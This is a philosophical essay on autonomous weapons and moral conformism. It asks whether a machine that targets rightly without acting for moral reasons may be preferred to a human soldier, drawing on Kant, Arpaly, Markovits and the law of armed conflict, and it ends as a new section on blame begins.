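# Moral conformism and moral reasons: can an autonomous weapon that acts rightly without moral reasons be preferred to a human soldier?

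## Autonomous weapons, the rules for killing in war, and the argument of 2015

An army that has to attack a defended position may soon be able to choose between sending human soldiers and sending autonomous weapons. A soldier can weigh moral reasons and hold his fire because the person in his sights is a child or is trying to surrender. But he also gets tired and frightened, and sometimes he shoots the wrong person. An autonomous weapon might make that mistake less often without having moral reasons for anything it does. Should the army prefer the weapon because it makes fewer mistakes, or does its lack of moral reasons count against it?

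Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that acting without moral reasons counts against an autonomous weapon. Commenting on their paper the same year, the philosopher John Danaher used the term *moral conformism* for reliably doing what morality requires without doing it for moral reasons. He illustrated the choice between soldier and machine with invented numbers. His soldier has sound moral judgment but is slow and misreads the scene, and picks a wrong target 20% of the time, while his machine does so 5% of the time. On these figures, sending the soldier means fifteen more wrongful attacks in every hundred, and anyone who prefers the soldier has to explain what could justify the extra attacks.

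### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. This definition closely follows one that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012. The political scientist Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, contrasts such weapons with semiautonomous ones, which attack only targets that a human operator has selected. Many writers describe human control in terms of a "loop" of decisions. A human is in the loop if the weapon cannot fire until a person acts, on the loop if the weapon can do everything alone but a supervisor can stop it, and out of the loop if nobody supervises it. The American definition covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, whereas Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses the term only for unsupervised ones.

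Israel's Harpy, an existing cruise missile, arguably fits the definition. It loiters over an area until it detects a certain type of radar, then destroys that radar. Nobody picks out the individual radar beforehand. Horowitz describes an imagined drone that looks exactly like the American MQ-9 Reaper, which human crews fly by remote control. Once someone activates it, the imagined drone flies off by itself, finds a particular person or group and fires missiles at them.

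Horowitz is not very worried about the Harpy, because he sees little ethical difference between launching it and firing a bullet. It will hit a radar on the roof of a school as readily as one on a military base, but a person decides to launch it, presumably with sufficient information. Far more is undecided when the drone is launched, because software must still determine which people fit the description and whether to kill them now.

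Purves and colleagues had in mind weapons more like the drone. They did not count the Phalanx, a gun that protects warships from missiles. Its crew normally chooses the targets, but when too many missiles come in at once, the crew can let the computer aim and fire. Purves and colleagues saw this as a sign of what was coming. The weapons they imagined make sophisticated decisions about targets, possibly ones that their own builders cannot explain, but they do not have humanlike minds and could not play chess or diagnose an illness.

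### Deployment and regulation at the end of 2026

More than two dozen militaries have defensive guns with an automatic mode, which have been in service for decades. Weapons that hunt for targets are newer, and less is clear about them. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in some conflict zones, though not widely, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Khaama Press, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, cites a Reuters report of concern about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The amount of human oversight varies from weapon to weapon, and outsiders will often struggle to establish it, since a strike looks the same whether or not somebody approved it.

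No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties, any one of which can block a decision. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 they gave a group of experts two more years to work out an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. In a statement published as the talks closed, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and limits on the rest.

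American policy on autonomous weapons is changing. A 2023 Defense Department directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Two months earlier, the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, and states that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told reporters that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets autonomously.

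### The rules for killing in war

Suppose an attacker, human or machine, finds an enemy ammunition truck parked beside a clinic. Three rules govern what may happen next.

*Distinction*, which philosophers often call discrimination, requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. The attacker may therefore target the truck but not the clinic. The rule also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, while civilians lose its protection when they take a direct part in the fighting, for as long as they do so. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. If the explosion would kill forty patients and destroy a few crates of rifle rounds, the attacker must not strike the truck, even though it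 is a military object. *Necessity* permits only as much force as a legitimate military purpose requires. If a small charge would put the truck out of action, the attacker may not flatten the street. Dombrovszki treats this last rule as part of proportionality.

The rules require different abilities. Much of distinction is perception, such as seeing whether a man holds a rifle or a stick, but context also matters, since not everyone who carries a rifle is fighting. Proportionality is harder to mechanise because it compares unlike things. Human Rights Watch, which proposed a ban on autonomous weapons in 2012, doubted that a machine could ever make this comparison, arguing that it is subjective and depends on context. Dombrovszki replies that judging whether an attack is proportionate is a computational task, and that machines are better than people at such tasks, though he grants that his predictions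 are speculative. His reply covers only half of the task. A computer may well estimate more accurately how many patients would die, but that estimate would not settle how many deaths a given military gain could justify.

These rules belong to both just war theory and the law of armed conflict, which are easy to confuse. Just war theory is a debate in moral philosophy, from Augustine and Aquinas to Michael Walzer, about when a war is justified and how people may fight it. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, consists of treaties and customs that bind states, most importantly the Geneva Conventions. The two mostly agree because the philosophers' principles of conduct are, as Dombrovszki puts it, the foundations of the law.

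The law of war and just war theory differ over motives. When lawyers assess a weapon, they look at what it does. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, cites two articles of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 35 prohibits weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and Article 36 obliges states to check new weapons before adopting them. Neither test depends on anyone's reasons for firing. Just war theorists have traditionally also required right intention, which means that force must be used for the reasons that justify it. An autonomous weapon could therefore pass every legal test and still be open to moral criticism, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's criticism is of this kind.

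### The argument of 2015

Many people recoil from the idea of machines that decide whom to kill, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants them banned worldwide. Purves and colleagues shared the aversion but found most of the philosophical arguments for it weak. They set two standards for a better argument.

The three philosophers held that a good objection to autonomous weapons must not depend on current technical defects. They wanted one that would apply to every future model. In 2016 Horowitz wrote that robots seemed close to being able to tell a person with a rifle from a person with a stick. Anyone who opposes autonomous weapons because they cannot yet do this has to drop the objection once the sensors improve. The philosophers accepted that their own premises might be false, and maintained only that, if the premises are true, no advance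 in engineering will make them false.

The other standard concerns driverless cars. Many people who dread autonomous weapons look forward to autonomous cars, and an objection to machine decisions in general would condemn both. The authors regarded sparing the cars as a virtue in an objection, but not a requirement. Dombrovszki, who considers the hostility to autonomous weapons a prejudice, argues that their objection does not spare the cars, because a car may also have to make life-and-death decisions, for instance when it cannot avoid hitting one of two people. He is right that the objection applies in such cases, but very few journeys involve one, whereas a weapon built to select human targets makes a life-and-death decision every time it fires.

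The 2015 objection differs from an older one, the *responsibility gap*, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow made famous in 2007. Sparrow's worry is that when an autonomous weapon kills someone wrongfully, nobody can fairly be blamed, whether programmer, commander or machine. The 2015 objection applies even to a killing that breaks no rule and for which nobody deserves blame.

Purves and colleagues offer two objections of their own. The first is that a machine cannot exercise moral judgment, because nobody can reduce moral judgment to a complete list of rules. The second is that even a machine that made all the right decisions would not make them for the right reasons, since it does not act for reasons at all. They support the second objection with two imagined soldiers, a racist and a sociopath, who obey the rules of war without being moved by the reasons that justify those rules. The second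 objection matters most for the choice between soldier and machine, because it applies even if the machine always acts rightly. Philosophers still dispute it, and Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls it unsound.

The authors claim that there is a strong *pro tanto* reason against using autonomous weapons for decisions about life and death, though they do not call for an absolute ban. A *pro tanto* reason always counts against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, someone who breaks a lunch date to drive an injured stranger to hospital does the right thing, but the promise was still a reason to keep the date, and they owe their friend an explanation.

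The 2015 paper applies the idea to landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, but a clever mine with sensors and software could let civilians pass and explode only under soldiers. The paper's argument implies a serious objection to the clever mine that does not apply to the ordinary one, because only the clever mine selects whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. The paper accepts this implication. It also says that the clever mine would be a moral improvement in one important respect, since it would spare people whom nobody may attack, and that a verdict on using it has to take both points into account. The paper treats autonomous weapons in general the same way. If they were significantly better than human soldiers, for example because they made fewer mistakes, that could outweigh the reason against them. If nothing outweighs that reason, using them could be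 wrong all things considered.

Critics tend to attack a stronger claim than the paper makes. Simpson and Madock both read it as arguing that deploying autonomous weapons is impermissible, and Madock's refutation depends on that reading. He imagines that nations agree to settle their wars with machines alone, in a zone without civilians, while every soldier stays at home. Nobody suffers or dies, so he argues that such a war must be permissible. Yet the machines still act for no reasons, so the objection implies that the war is impermissible, and Madock concludes that the objection is mistaken. This is a good argument against an absolute prohibition, but it does little to refute a pro tanto reason, which the lives of all those soldiers could easily outweigh. The reason may not even apply to Madock's war, because machines that fight only other machines never decide whether a human being dies.

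## Doing what morality requires and doing it for moral reasons

People can also do the right thing without moral reasons. The best-known example is in Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where a merchant charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child buys from him as cheaply as anyone else. He treats his customers honestly, but he does so because it is profitable in a busy market, not out of principle or affection for them.

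Kant describes the merchant as acting in conformity with duty but not from duty. Anyone who does what duty requires acts in conformity with it, whatever their motive. To act from duty, they must also do it because it is their duty. Danaher's moral conformist resembles the merchant but must also do the right thing reliably.

### Can good design replace a good motive?

Kant thought that conformity to morality without a moral motive was "contingent and precarious", because a non-moral motive would sometimes produce right acts but more often wrong ones. In 1981 the Kant scholar Barbara Herman explained the problem using Kant's example of a merchant. His interest in profit leads him to charge fair prices only while fairness is profitable. It also gives him a reason to cheat a stranger who does not know the usual price and will never come back.

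Herman thought that kindness could fail in a similar way. Someone who simply likes to help might see a person struggling with a heavy painting outside a museum and help carry it, even though that person is stealing it. She concluded that an act has moral worth only if the agent did it out of concern for its rightness, because otherwise it is an accident that the act was right. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, replies that few people are so indiscriminate. Isserow would gladly help a friend set up a computer, but it does not follow that she would help the friend set off a nuclear bomb. This is a fair defence of kindness, but not of the merchant, whose motive is a reason to cheat when cheating is profitable.

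A well-designed autonomous weapon might seem to escape Herman's criticism. It has no profits to protect. If its engineers had tested it thoroughly and it held fire whenever morality required it to, its conduct would not be precarious, and Kant's prediction that wrong acts will outnumber right ones would be false of it.

Arpaly answers this in *Moral Worth* (2002) by imagining a world in which an invisible hand makes the pursuit of profit reliably lead to right acts. Kant's merchant would still charge fair prices there, but Arpaly thinks his good conduct would in one sense still be an accident, because what attracts him to fair prices has nothing to do with what makes them right. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel.

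Herman and Arpaly worry about different ways in which a right act can be accidental. It can be accidental because it could easily have gone wrong, a risk that good engineering can largely remove. It can also be accidental because the agent's motive has no connection with what makes the act right, and more testing does not create that connection.

One might object that a weapon's good conduct does have such a connection, through its designers. Suppose a town council sets the fine for overcharging so high that cheating never pays. The merchant's honesty is then no accident, since the council wanted fair prices and arranged for them. But the credit belongs to the council, and the merchant is no more admirable. Engineers who build a weapon to spare civilians are in the council's position. Just as the council can deter only the kinds of fraud it has thought of, the engineers can test the weapon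 only in conditions they have thought of. In other conditions Herman's worry still applies, because it would be an accident if the weapon acted rightly.

### Markovits's account and Huckleberry Finn

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) explains what the merchant lacks without appealing to a motive of duty. On her account, an act has moral worth if and only if the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons that make it right. Suppose a man pulls a child out of a burning house. The rescue is right because the child needs help and her life has value. His act has moral worth if he went in for those reasons, even if he never thought about duty, but not if he went in to get on television. Purves and colleagues restate their second objection in Markovits's terms, arguing that autonomous weapons are morally problematic because they cannot perform morally worthy acts.

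Herman holds that moral worth requires a concern for rightness itself. Arpaly argues that this concern is neither sufficient nor necessary. To show that it is not sufficient, she imagines an extremist named Ron, who believes that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. Ron would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. Arpaly gives him no credit for acting rightly out of this concern, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why it would be wrong to kill her.

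She uses Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* to show that the concern is not necessary. Huck, a white boy in the American South before the Civil War, is travelling down a river on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everyone he knows, Huck regards helping a slave escape as stealing. He tries to find an excuse for protecting Jim, fails, and resolves to turn him in. But when he meets two slave hunters, he cannot do it, and tells them that the man on his raft is white. Afterwards he reproaches himself for being weak.

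On Herman's view, Huck's act has no moral worth because he believes he is doing wrong. Arpaly thinks its worth depends on what stopped him from betraying Jim. If it was an instinct, like the one that makes people fond of animals with big eyes, then he did not act for a reason and deserves no praise. But on the reading she prefers, Huck has spent weeks talking to Jim and has come to see him as a person like himself, though he has never put this into words. Betraying Jim would be wrong because Jim is a person, and Huck holds back for the same reason. So he acts for the right reason without knowing that it is right, and on Markovits's account he deserves credit.

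Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that this is what happens in the story. He compares Arpaly's Huck to patients with blindsight, who can avoid obstacles without being aware of seeing them. When Twain read the episode aloud on tour in the 1890s, he added a line in which Huck cannot tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Holton thinks Huck is confused rather than convinced that he is doing wrong, and half recognises that his loyalty to Jim is moral. Arpaly has said that her argument does not depend on reading Twain correctly. Logically it doesn't, but if philosophers struggle to find realistic examples of people who act for moral reasons without any inkling of it, such people may be rare. Markovits's account is unaffected, since it credits Huck whether or not he has an inkling.

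Another objection is that people who act for the right reasons may still act rightly only by chance. Toppinen (2018), in *From duty for the right reasons*, discusses an example from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa. Jean drives a friend to an important meeting to spare her embarrassment, which is what makes the lift right. But this motive would not stop Jean from murdering the friend's ex-boyfriend if he were the source of the embarrassment. Sliwa therefore requires the agent to know that the act is right. Isserow finds this too demanding. A man might jump in to save a drowning child while only slightly more confident than not that he ought to risk his life. He would not know that he was doing right, but few people would refuse him praise.

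Isserow herself proposes that the agent must care about something morally relevant, either the act's rightness or what makes it right, and must have justified beliefs about what she is doing. She adds that reliability is no substitute for justification, and would withhold praise from someone whose moral beliefs were reliably true but whose moral success looked like pure accident from their own perspective.

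### Four ways to spare a surrendering soldier

Suppose an enemy soldier comes out of a farmhouse with his hands up. He is surrendering, so nobody may attack him. An attacker might come to spare him in at least four ways.

A surrendering man may survive only by luck. Suppose a sentry gun fires at every warm body it detects, but its heat sensor has just failed, so the man walks past unharmed. People can also do the right thing by luck. Isserow describes a woman who sincerely wants to do her duty but has no idea whether she ought to give to famine relief. She tosses a coin and donates because it lands tails. She does her duty, but a soldier who tossed a coin to decide whether to spare the surrendering man would deserve no more credit than the broken gun.

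Suppose instead that the gun works and has a camera, and software that stops it from firing at anyone whose arms are above their shoulders. The engineers chose this rule because people in that posture are nearly always surrendering. The man survives, and so will most of those who surrender after him. The design is reliable, but shooting him would be wrong because he is surrendering, not because his arms are raised. The gun will fire at a man who surrenders but can't raise his arms because his shoulder is broken. It will also hold fire while enemy troops who have learned the rule walk up to it with their arms in the air.

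Human soldiers look for raised hands too. But a soldier who cares whether a man is surrendering treats raised hands as evidence, and she will look for other evidence when he is wounded and cannot lift his arms. Toppinen suggests loosening Markovits's condition so that someone who acts on good evidence that an act is right can also satisfy it, which would cover this soldier. It would not cover a soldier who spares people with raised hands only because he fears a court martial, and so acts from self-interest like Kant's merchant, or one who spares them purely from drill. Arpaly, following Aristotle, observes that a well-drilled soldier may defend his city as dependably as a brave one without showing courage.

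Engineers could replace the posture rule with a system trained on thousands of recorded surrenders. This system would hold fire when the man with the broken shoulder drops his rifle and kneels, and when a crew abandons a burning tank and throws its weapons away. It would still fire at troops who raise their hands as a trick. It would track surrender itself, whatever surrender looks like, but it would not understand why surrender matters.

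This lack of understanding need not make its success an accident. The philosopher Zoë Johnson King argues that anyone who has no idea that she is doing a certain kind of act does it only accidentally. Holton answers that a cyclist turns left by first steering briefly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean into the turn. Most cyclists do this every time without knowing it. They have learned to do it and do it reliably when they need to, so it is hardly an accident.

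A soldier like Arpaly's Huck is a human counterpart to the trained system. His sergeant has taught him that sparing an enemy is cowardice, and he believes it. But when the man comes out of the farmhouse, the soldier cannot pull the trigger, and he despises himself for it. If he spares the man because the man has given up the fight, he acts for the reason that makes sparing him right, although he does not recognise it as a moral reason.

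The soldier and the trained system both respond to the fact that the man is surrendering, and both would act differently if he were not. Holton treats this kind of dependence as a minimum requirement for acting for a reason. If it were also enough, the trained system would act for moral reasons. Purves and colleagues deny that machines act for reasons at all, so they must hold that acting for a reason requires something more, which the soldier has and the system lacks.

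In the remaining case, a soldier sees that the man is surrendering, understands that someone who has given up the fight is no longer a legitimate target, and holds her fire for that reason. She can apply the same reason in situations she wasn't trained for. If the man's comrade keeps shooting from a window behind him, she will see that the comrade's choice does not cancel the surrender. Herman, Arpaly, Markovits and Isserow would all give her credit for holding her fire.

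But understanding does not make her reliable. At dusk she may mistake the raised hands for a raised rifle and kill him. Danaher's soldier has sound moral judgment and still picks a wrong target 20% of the time. Moral worth does not require reliability either. Markovits describes a dog-lover who risks his life to save a drowning stranger, but who would have let the stranger drown if his dog had been in the water as well. That reflects on his character, but he still deserves credit for the rescue. So a soldier can deserve full credit for sparing one man and still be a poor choice for the next mission.

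A moral conformist reliably does what morality requires, but not for moral reasons. The gun with the broken sensor is not a conformist, because it will probably kill the next man who surrenders. The gun with the posture rule is one, at least where people surrender in the way its engineers expected, and so is the soldier who acts from drill or fear. If machines do not act for reasons, the trained system is a more reliable conformist, because it still spares the right people when their posture doesn't show whether they are surrendering. The soldier who cannot pull the trigger is not a conformist, however reliable, because he acts for a moral reason. A follower of Herman would presumably disagree, because Herman requires a concern for rightness. The soldier who understands is not a conformist on anyone's account.

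A test may not reveal the difference between the two grades of machine. If everyone who surrendered in the trials raised their arms, the gun with the posture rule and the trained system would get the same score, but they would behave differently the first time somebody surrendered in another way. A figure like the 5% that Danaher gives his machine therefore holds only for conditions similar to those of the test, and an army would also want to know what the machine was responding to.

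### Acts, agents and deployments

Arguments about moral conformism often conflate judgments about an act, about the agent who does it, and about the decision to give that agent the job.

Holding fire was the right act in all four cases. The surrendering man had a claim not to be shot, and no one violated it, even in the case of the broken gun. Arpaly points out that philosophers who disagree about nearly everything else can agree on this. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, held that a motive cannot make an act right or wrong, but matters a great deal in judging the person who acted. Kant never denied that the merchant did the right thing. Two people may give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other on the advice of an accountant. The donations are equally good, although only the compassionate donor deserves much praise. The philosopher Nathan Wood has since applied this distinction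 between act and agent to the racist and sociopathic soldiers of the 2015 paper.

Purves and colleagues defend the view that an agent must have the right intention to act rightly. If they are correct, moral conformism in the strict sense is impossible. An agent without moral reasons would never do everything that morality requires, however well it chose its targets. It could at most match right action outwardly. Markovits also sees a link between moral worth and right action. She argues that her account of moral worth has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism, which she treats as an objection to utilitarianism.

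People decide whether to deploy an autonomous weapon, and that decision is separate from the weapon's own actions. A general may send one because it will kill fewer civilians, or because a minister is worried about how military funerals will affect an election. Even if the weapon acts for no reason and its actions have no moral worth, the general's choice can be right or wrong and can have moral worth, and the general can deserve praise or blame for it.

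The 2015 argument therefore needs a further premise. Even if an autonomous weapon can never perform a morally worthy act, that is a fact about the agent and does not by itself count against sending the weapon. Kant remarked that other causes could bring about the good effects of an action, even the happiness of other people, without a rational will. He concluded that moral worth must lie in something other than effects. But a general choosing between a soldier and a machine may care mainly about one effect, the number of people who die wrongfully, and Kant's remark is consistent with a machine doing as well as a person in that respect.

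In ordinary life people often choose agents without asking about their motives. Parents who send a child out for bread would rather the child went to Kant's merchant, who charges fairly out of self-interest, than to a kind baker who miscalculates and overcharges one child in five. Purves and colleagues therefore need the premise that it is wrong, at least pro tanto, to entrust decisions about killing to an agent that cannot act for moral reasons, even when it decides correctly. They use the racist and the sociopathic soldier to argue that killing differs from selling bread in this respect. The lack of anyone who deserves praise when a machine does well cannot replace that premise, since they call this a "merit gap" and find it much less worrying than the responsibility gap.

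## Empirical, moral and practical mistakes in targeting

The usual argument for using autonomous weapons is that they would make fewer mistakes than soldiers. But a machine that is good at avoiding some kinds of mistake may be bad at avoiding others. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish three kinds. An *empirical mistake* is getting wrong a fact that bears on the decision, such as whether a man is armed. A *moral mistake* is getting wrong what the facts permit or require. A *practical mistake* is carrying out a sound decision badly, for example too late or off target. Each can lead to *wrongful targeting*, an attack on a person or object that is not a permissible target. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser grant that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers.

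### One decision at a checkpoint

Suppose a guard, either a soldier or an autonomous weapon, watches the road to a checkpoint that insurgents have attacked twice this month with shoulder-fired rockets. Late one afternoon, a farmer comes up the road with a length of irrigation pipe on one shoulder. The guard has to work out what is there, decide what may be done about it, and then do it. If all goes well, the guard recognizes the pipe, concludes that there is no reason to shoot, and lets the farmer pass.

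Now suppose the guard mistakes the pipe for a rocket launcher and kills the farmer with an accurate shot. This mistake is purely empirical. A man about to fire a rocket at the checkpoint would be a legitimate target, so the guard's moral verdict would be sound if the facts were as they seemed.

In another version, the guard recognises that the man is a farmer with a pipe but shoots him anyway, following a rule that permits shooting anyone who comes within a hundred metres. A soldier might have learned this rule from his comrades, and a weapon might have got it from its programmers. The killing is a moral mistake, so a better camera would not have prevented it.

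A moral mistake need not break the law. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt 2021) retells a story from Paul Scharre, who served with an American sniper team in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled the team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her, although an autonomous weapon might have done so legally. If shooting her would have been wrong, that weapon could get every fact right, obey the law and still make a moral mistake.

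Suppose now that a real attacker, an insurgent with a launcher, kneels at the roadside while the farmer walks some way behind him. If the guard identifies both men correctly and rightly decides to shoot the insurgent, but misses and kills the farmer, the guard has made a practical mistake. It is also a practical mistake to shoot the insurgent if he throws down his launcher and raises his hands after the guard has decided to fire but while the guard can still stop.

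Some shots go wrong without any mistake. Devitt compares an expert archer, who waits for a lull in the wind, with a novice who shoots rashly. If a sudden gust carries the expert's arrow into a bystander, that is bad luck. People have mostly regarded such harm as terrible but not immoral, because nobody can call an arrow back. But some missiles can change course in flight. If a child walks into the target building after launch and the missile could still turn away, its failure to do so is a mistake. As weapons improve, some harm that used to be bad luck therefore becomes error.

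Two mistakes can also combine. Suppose the guard takes the pipe for a rifle and believes that anyone with a rifle may be shot, although herders in this valley carry rifles to protect their flocks. Correcting either mistake would have saved the farmer. A guard who recognised the pipe would not have applied the rule about rifles, and a guard who knew that carrying a rifle is not enough would have had time to look again. If investigators noticed only the misidentification, they might order better binoculars, which would not protect a herder who really was carrying a rifle.

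Mistakes can also cancel out, as when a guard mistakes the pipe a farmer is carrying for a launcher, fires and misses. The farmer is unharmed, so neither mistake shows up in the death toll. In an example from Devitt, a soldier concludes that someone is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating them. The soldier is right, but only by luck. The charity treats wounded fighters too, so the same reasoning will sometimes lead the soldier to mistake a fighter for a civilian. Mistakes of that sort also kill people, usually the soldier's comrades. An army can nearly always reduce wrongful targeting by making a weapon slower to fire, but it may then lose more of its own soldiers.

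### Hostile intent, surrender and excessive harm

Empirical and moral mistakes in targeting can be hard to separate in practice. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller break targeting decisions into separate tasks. In one example, an attacker sees women cutting grass with sickles where the enemy has attacked before. To avoid shooting them, the attacker must recognise that they wear neither uniforms nor insignia, that they are cutting grass and not digging trenches, and that they are holding sickles and not rifles. These are questions of fact, but somebody first had to decide that digging trenches for fighters can make a civilian a target and that cutting grass cannot. A person who drew up the wrong list of such activities would make a moral mistake long before anyone fired.

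The example comes from a real shooting in Afghanistan, in which American soldiers inferred hostile intent partly from earlier attacks in the area. Whether someone intends to attack is a question of fact, though often a hard one to answer, while how sure a guard must be before shooting is a moral question. Suppose a hundred people walk up to checkpoints with long objects on their shoulders and ignore the first shout, and ten of them are attackers. A guard who believes that ninety are attackers makes an empirical mistake. A guard who knows the true figure and shoots anyway makes a moral mistake, because he thinks a one-in-ten chance is enough, and he will kill nine harmless people for every attacker. Both guards could truthfully report that they had feared an attack, so investigators would struggle to tell the two mistakes apart.

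Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, told a UN expert group in 2021 that complying with the law of war requires "context-specific, value-based judgment by human beings". The checkpoint example supports them in part, because no sensor can reveal how much risk to impose on passers-by. However, engineers can make some of that judgment in advance by setting the confidence level at which a weapon fires. An inquiry can look up that setting, but it cannot look up a soldier's threshold. One setting may not suit both a quiet road and a road under attack, though.

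Recognising surrender may require moral judgement as well as factual judgement. Trabucco and Heller argue that an attacker need only recognise acts that clearly express an intention to surrender, such as raising a white flag, and that machines will eventually be able to do this if they cannot already. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, thinks it is harder, because the signals vary between countries and types of unit, so an attacker has to recognise intentions. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves in the enemy's hands, and they intend the enemy to see this. They also intend to make it so plain that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. Whether they have made it plain enough depends partly on how much care an attacker owes them.

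Article 41 of the First Additional Protocol sets a similar legal standard, protecting anyone who "is recognized", or "should be recognized", as *hors de combat* (out of the fight). An attacker who overlooks a surrender that a careful person would have noticed cannot excuse the attack by saying he believed nobody had surrendered.

Suppose the insurgents fake surrender, raising their hands whenever the weapon turns towards them and picking up their launcher as soon as it moves on. This is perfidy, a breach of the law of war, and Sparrow accepts that an attacker may sometimes fire on people who seem to be surrendering if it is reasonable to conclude that they are pretending. But he notes that a weapon may be unable to take prisoners. If no troops arrive to do so, people who surrendered sincerely may take up arms again after a reasonable time. The same movements can therefore be perfidy or a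 legitimate return to the fight, and even a complete video recording would not settle what counts as a reasonable time.

Umbrello and Wood (2021) argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that people can be out of the fight without surrendering. They imagine tanks in the desert meeting enemy soldiers who have only rifles and cannot call for help. Since the riflemen cannot harm the tanks, they conclude that the crews may not attack them. If friendly foot soldiers were walking beside the tanks, the riflemen would be legitimate targets because they could kill those soldiers. By this reasoning, a heavily armoured autonomous weapon might have to spare people whom a human soldier would be allowed to shoot.

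A tank crew might know all these facts and still open fire, believing that an armed enemy is always a legitimate target. If Umbrello and Wood are right, the crew makes a moral mistake but no empirical one. It is less clear whether they are right. The law allows attacks on soldiers asleep in their barracks, who are just as powerless, and Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct answer to a similar objection about a troop train far from the front. Trabucco and Heller dismiss their view by pointing out that white flags are easy to recognise, but that does not help with riflemen who have not raised one.

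Empirical and moral mistakes are easier to separate in judgments of proportionality. Suppose the insurgent kneels beside a line of waiting cars. A guard who expects return fire to kill one civilian, when the evidence indicates six, makes an empirical mistake. A guard who correctly expects six deaths and thinks killing one insurgent justifies them makes a moral mistake, if six is excessive. Even counting the deaths involves some judgment. If the gunfire destroys an ambulance, someone has to decide whether to include patients who may die the next week because it is unavailable.

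The distinction between the three kinds of mistake survives these cases if it is used to classify mistakes rather than questions. "Is he hostile?" is a single question, but a guard can get either its factual or its moral part wrong. One test is whether the guard would still have fired on the farmer knowing all the facts. If so, the mistake was moral. This test fails for the guard who shoots on a one-in-ten chance, because that guard would have held fire if certain that the man was a farmer. A second test is whether the guard's estimate of the risk fitted the evidence. This guard's estimate did, so the mistake was moral.

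Trabucco and Heller suggest letting a weapon attack on its own only those targets that are unquestionably lawful. They write that this would essentially guarantee that the weapon respected the principle of distinction. This restriction would remove many occasions for moral mistakes, but a weapon that may attack only tanks will still destroy a tractor if it mistakes the tractor for a tank.

### Two meanings of "moral mistake"

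Danaher describes a moral mistake as a failure to use the right moral judgments to guide one's actions. That description fits two different failures. A guard may reach the wrong verdict, for example by deciding that it is permissible to shoot a farmer for coming too close. Or the guard may act as a moral conformist, correctly letting the farmer pass without moral judgment playing any part.

Both meanings of "moral mistake" occur in the debate over the 2015 paper. Danaher reports the paper's objection as being that even a machine that conformed to morality better than a soldier would keep making moral mistakes, because it would not act for moral reasons. But according to a note in the paper, the reason against autonomous weapons could be outweighed if they made fewer "moral or practical mistakes" than soldiers. If acting without moral reasons were itself a moral mistake, a weapon would make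 one every time it fired or held fire, so it could not make fewer than a soldier. The note therefore makes sense only if a moral mistake is a wrong verdict.

On that meaning, the objection Danaher reports does not follow. A student who copies a brilliant classmate's answers may understand nothing and still get every answer right. Showing that machines will reach wrong verdicts requires a further premise, such as the paper's claim that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a complete list of rules. Even if that claim is true, it implies at most that machines will sometimes be wrong. Soldiers are sometimes wrong too, and trials could help to establish whether soldiers or machines are wrong more often.

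If a moral mistake is instead any decision made without moral reasons, and machines do not act for reasons, the objection follows immediately. But it is also much less alarming, because the farmer who walks home past the weapon has lost nothing. This definition also oddly implies that Kant's merchant makes a moral mistake whenever he charges a child a fair price. And it implies that a conscientious soldier makes no moral mistake if she agonises over a boy carrying water to insurgents, wrongly concludes that she must shoot him, and kills someone she should have spared.

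The ambiguity can also lead to double counting. Danaher's hypothetical 5% for the machine is the rate at which it picks morally wrong targets, including any it picks because of a wrong verdict. Someone who replies that the machine also makes moral mistakes is either counting those victims twice or making a separate point about reasons. The separate point may be important, but not because of the victims, who are already counted. It is clearer to call only wrong verdicts moral mistakes, and to describe a weapon that always reaches the right verdict as acting without moral reasons.

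### Blame, excuse and remedy

The farmer dies whichever mistake the guard makes, and he has done nothing in any version to make himself a legitimate target. The mistakes differ in what people can fairly say about the guard.

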